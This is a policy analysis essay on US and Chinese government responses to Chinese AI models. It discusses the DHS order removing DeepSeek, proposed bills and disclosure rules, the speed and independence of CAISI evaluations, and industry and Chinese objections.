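The United States first restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, through a law passed in December 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS published it only on 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If those days ran from 24 July, the period ended four weeks before the order became public.

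DHS used a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Under it, a council of officials from several departments recommends excluding a supplier, and DHS, the Defense Department or the Director of National Intelligence can then issue the order. The first public order under the law came in September 2025 and concerned the software company Acronis. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that contractors entering new contracts could no longer supply Acronis products to the agencies covered by the order. Such an order therefore also applies to private companies, but only in their work for the government.

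Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. The department notes that the servers are in China, that Chinese law gives its intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems, and that the service collects personal information from people who open accounts. It also cites research that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

The order nevertheless extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording seems to include an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, where none of those reasons applies. The only other reason that might apply is the order's warning that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Weights in the usual file format can't contain ordinary malware, since they are only numbers. Other security vulnerabilities are more plausible, and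 CAISI had already published evidence of them from its hijacking tests.

Bot Mutiny reports that the order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and the analysis of the iPhone app. None of these is a comparative evaluation, though DHS may have cited one in a footnote that Bot Mutiny doesn't list. CAISI's results could also have influenced the order without being cited, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a seat on the council that recommended the order. But a contractor whose product uses DeepSeek's weights can't tell from the published reasons what a safer version would have to do differently.

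The order also covers only one company, DeepSeek. Reuters found in September 2026 that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The risk may be small, since the regulations are public. But an agency could comply with the order by replacing DeepSeek with another Chinese model that had done worse in the same tests.

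### Plans in Congress and the White House

Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen behind the House investigation, wants to close this gap with the No Adversarial AI Act, which he introduced in 2025 with the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi. ThePrint reports that the bill would bar federal executive agencies from using AI models developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and would have the council keep a list of them. The bill had not passed by October 2026, when Moolenaar said it would build on the DHS order "if passed" (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). Another bill, which moved forward in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

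The House report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations. Smalley lists the main ones, which include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This ban fits badly with the call for evaluation, because if a model's origin is enough to exclude it from a power station, no evaluation can change the outcome. Evaluations would still matter for uses outside the ban, such as customer service, and for warning defenders about new attack skills.

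The chairmen support their case with comparative evaluations, unlike most of the governments that acted on DeepSeek. In their foreword they cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and an American developer's finding that it built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Those results are a good reason to repair vulnerable software faster, but they give little reason to stop a contractor from using GLM-5.3, because being better at attacking others doesn't make a model more dangerous to its own user.

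The chairmen asked President Trump to help build an American alternative by giving developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and directing agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. This would reduce dependence on China without bans. It would not reduce misuse and could increase it, because a strong American open-weight model would be just as useful to criminals.

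The White House has considered a milder measure than a ban. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the proposal would go further. Moolenaar welcomed the idea and said risks remained even when American companies ran the models on their own infrastructure.

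Disclosure would help customers only if it described their exposure. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own systems. A notice reading "we use Chinese AI" would apply equally to that arrangement and to DeepSeek's own app. A useful notice would also give the model's version, who hosts it and what data it handles. The wording also matters legally. American courts generally let the government require plain factual statements, but in 2015 an appeals court struck down a rule requiring companies to state publicly that their products had "not been found" to be free of conflict minerals.

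The most direct link between testing and buying is an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. NIST says the agreement will support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a government platform that gives agencies access to AI models. Buyers could compare models before choosing one, and reject a poorly defended model from any country.

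### How fast an assessment should be

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. In June 2026 it complained that the department's assessments had come out weeks or months late, even after the technical work was complete.

CAISI took 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2 to finish its assessment and another nine to publish it. Moonshot had announced the more capable Kimi K3 the day before publication. The assessment of K3 appeared within a week of that announcement, before the weights were released, but CAISI and UK AISI ran only a selection of tests.

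In 72 hours, an agency that had prepared could run automated tests of attack skills, refusals and hijacking. An experienced team could probably also remove the model's refusals and measure what it would then do. The agency would not have time to run a biology trial with human participants, or to train the model in new skills and then test it properly, and it would have barely started searching for backdoors.

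A short test can easily miss rare successes. Kimi K3 completed all of UK AISI's simulated company network in one run out of ten. If its true success rate was 10%, ten runs would produce no successes 35% of the time, and three runs would produce none 73% of the time. A tight deadline also leaves less time to find mistakes. With only three days, the Japanese institute might have published its first, mistaken ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3.

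Errors of this kind nearly always make a model look weaker than it is. If a model builds a working exploit on the first day, later testing won't undo that result, and defenders can start checking their software at once. A model that fails may still succeed with more time or a better set-up. An early notice could therefore report what the model has done and list what remains untested, without calling the model safe. CAISI could publish the full assessment when it is ready.

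A three-day deadline makes less sense for procurement decisions. An agency can wait before adopting a new model, and a ban based on a hurried test could be hard to reverse. CAISI is also too small to meet such a deadline when several Chinese developers release models within a few weeks of each other. It would do better to issue early notices only for models that seem likely to cross a dangerous threshold, and leave the rest to the twice-yearly reports on Chinese AI that CNAS also proposes.

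### Who assesses the assessors

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that American AI "dominates". The same page describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government, which gives it a further stake in American products succeeding.

This probably affects the presentation more than the measurements. In its announcement, CAISI lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged behind, along with performance, cost and security. It also warns that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI therefore treats low adoption as a shortcoming of the model and growing adoption as a danger to the country. Both could be worth reporting, but only the growth in adoption has much to do with security.

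CAISI has since published several results favorable to Chinese models. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests, and that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 worked. An agency bending its measurements to promote American products would probably not have published either result.

Political control over what CAISI publishes is a more serious problem. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Lutnick about it on behalf of the committee's Democrats. He noted that Collin Burns had lost his job leading CAISI after four days in April, and that Burns' successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. But he also wrote in the letter that the White House had ousted both men, so it is unclear whether Fall left voluntarily. Khanna also cited press reports that the administration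 had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments, and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies.

Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to test for both and publish the results "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion over what to release. Readers can't tell whether CAISI stopped testing, found little, or had its results withheld.

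A government that wants to sell American AI has a reason to publicise bad results for Chinese models, but a president trying to improve relations with Beijing has a reason to withhold them. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026 and struck what The Jerusalem Post called a notably warm tone. CAISI could protect itself against both pressures by announcing in advance which models it would test, which results it would publish and when, so that outsiders could at least see if a result was missing.

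Assessments by competitors raise a different problem, because the assessor may gain commercially from the result. Readers should know that the American developer whose test of GLM-5.3 the House chairmen cite in their foreword, without naming it, is Anthropic, which sells closed models. The finding holds up fairly well, because the Japanese institute, which has nothing to sell, got similar results on ExploitBench. Companies also have skilled staff and strong models for comparison, so governments shouldn't ignore their work and could treat it as a reason to run their own test.

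A joint test such as the one on Kimi K3 makes it harder for either government to distort the result, since the other has the data. It protects less well against shared mistakes, because both institutes may use the same software and settings. A separate replication is better for catching those mistakes, and open weights make replication unusually easy. Any government with enough computing power can run the same weights CAISI tested, whereas a comparison of hosted services may be impossible to repeat a month later.

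Replication also requires published methods. NIST has issued guidance encouraging evaluators to state the statistical model behind their results, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. Private benchmarks such as PortBench remain a problem, because publishing the tasks would spoil them. CAISI could share the tasks in confidence with an institute in another country, which could check that they are fair and run some of them itself. A third government that distrusts both the United States and China would get more value from even a few tests of its own than from a longer report by either country.

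### The case against restriction

Companies that use Chinese models argue that they have already dealt with the main risk. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", and that it uses a few Chinese open models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. This is a good answer to the worry about data going to China, but it doesn't address hijacking or hidden behaviour, so Moolenaar is right that some risk remains. The size of that risk depends on what the models can do inside Airbnb's systems.

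Open-source advocates add that a restriction would be expensive and easy to evade. In 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks. Models have become much better at cyberattack since then, so that conclusion should be reassessed. But the practical objection still applies, because a restriction on American users would leave foreign attackers with the same weights and take a tool away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

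Even the House investigators accept part of this case. A committee aide told CNBC, as quoted on Slashdot, that they were asking whether the country was doing enough on open weights so that companies and defenders don't have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones that work well. Officials were nonetheless considering procurement bans that would also apply to companies serving the government.

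The strongest reply to the companies comes from Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who told Smalley that companies and utilities always ignore security when they can lower their initial costs. "Always" is too strong, given the precautions Airbnb describes, but he is right that a utility saves money by adopting a cheap model while its customers suffer much of the harm from a blackout. That justifies rules for agents that can operate a power grid, whatever their origin, but not for a chatbot that answers questions about holiday rentals.

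### China's replies and its own debate

The Chinese government has replied mainly by questioning American motives. After the DHS order, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security". In response to the disclosure plan, the embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". Neither statement addresses the hijacking tests or DeepSeek's handling of data.

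In February 2025, China's foreign ministry said that the country had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This gives foreign users limited reassurance, because an order to hand over data can be legal in China. CNAS points to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

DeepSeek has been franker than the government about the weakness of open weights. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company reported that the model was considerably less safe without the risk controls used in its own service, and advised others who deployed the weights to add similar ones. American testers had reached much the same conclusion, but Lutnick presented it as a reason to avoid foreign AI.

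Chinese officials worry about foreign models too. CNAS notes that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western systems, trained on data reflecting Western political values, could subtly influence their users. CNAS has almost the same concern about Chinese models.

People in China debating open weights are weighing influence abroad against control at home. Openly published models win foreign users and prestige, and Xi Jinping has called for encouraging open source. But once a model is published, its developer can no longer control who uses it or what they turn it into. China's 2025 national AI safety framework identifies some of these dangers, including flaws that spread from an open model to the products built on it. Legal experts have proposed that developers keep the most sensitive models private or inside China, an argument similar to that of American critics of open release.

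Existing Chinese rules cover only part of the problem. CNAS describes a central registry of AI products offered to the public, whose developers must first pass a security assessment, and rules that give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Chinese regulators can therefore examine evidence that CAISI lacks. CNAS considers the system an instrument of political control, with little connection to safety in the Western sense. Political control is probably its main purpose, but that doesn't explain Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. If Beijing made such delays compulsory and shared the test results, foreign governments would learn about a model's dangerous skills before anyone could download it. They would also have to decide how far to trust a Chinese assessor, as other countries already must with CAISI.
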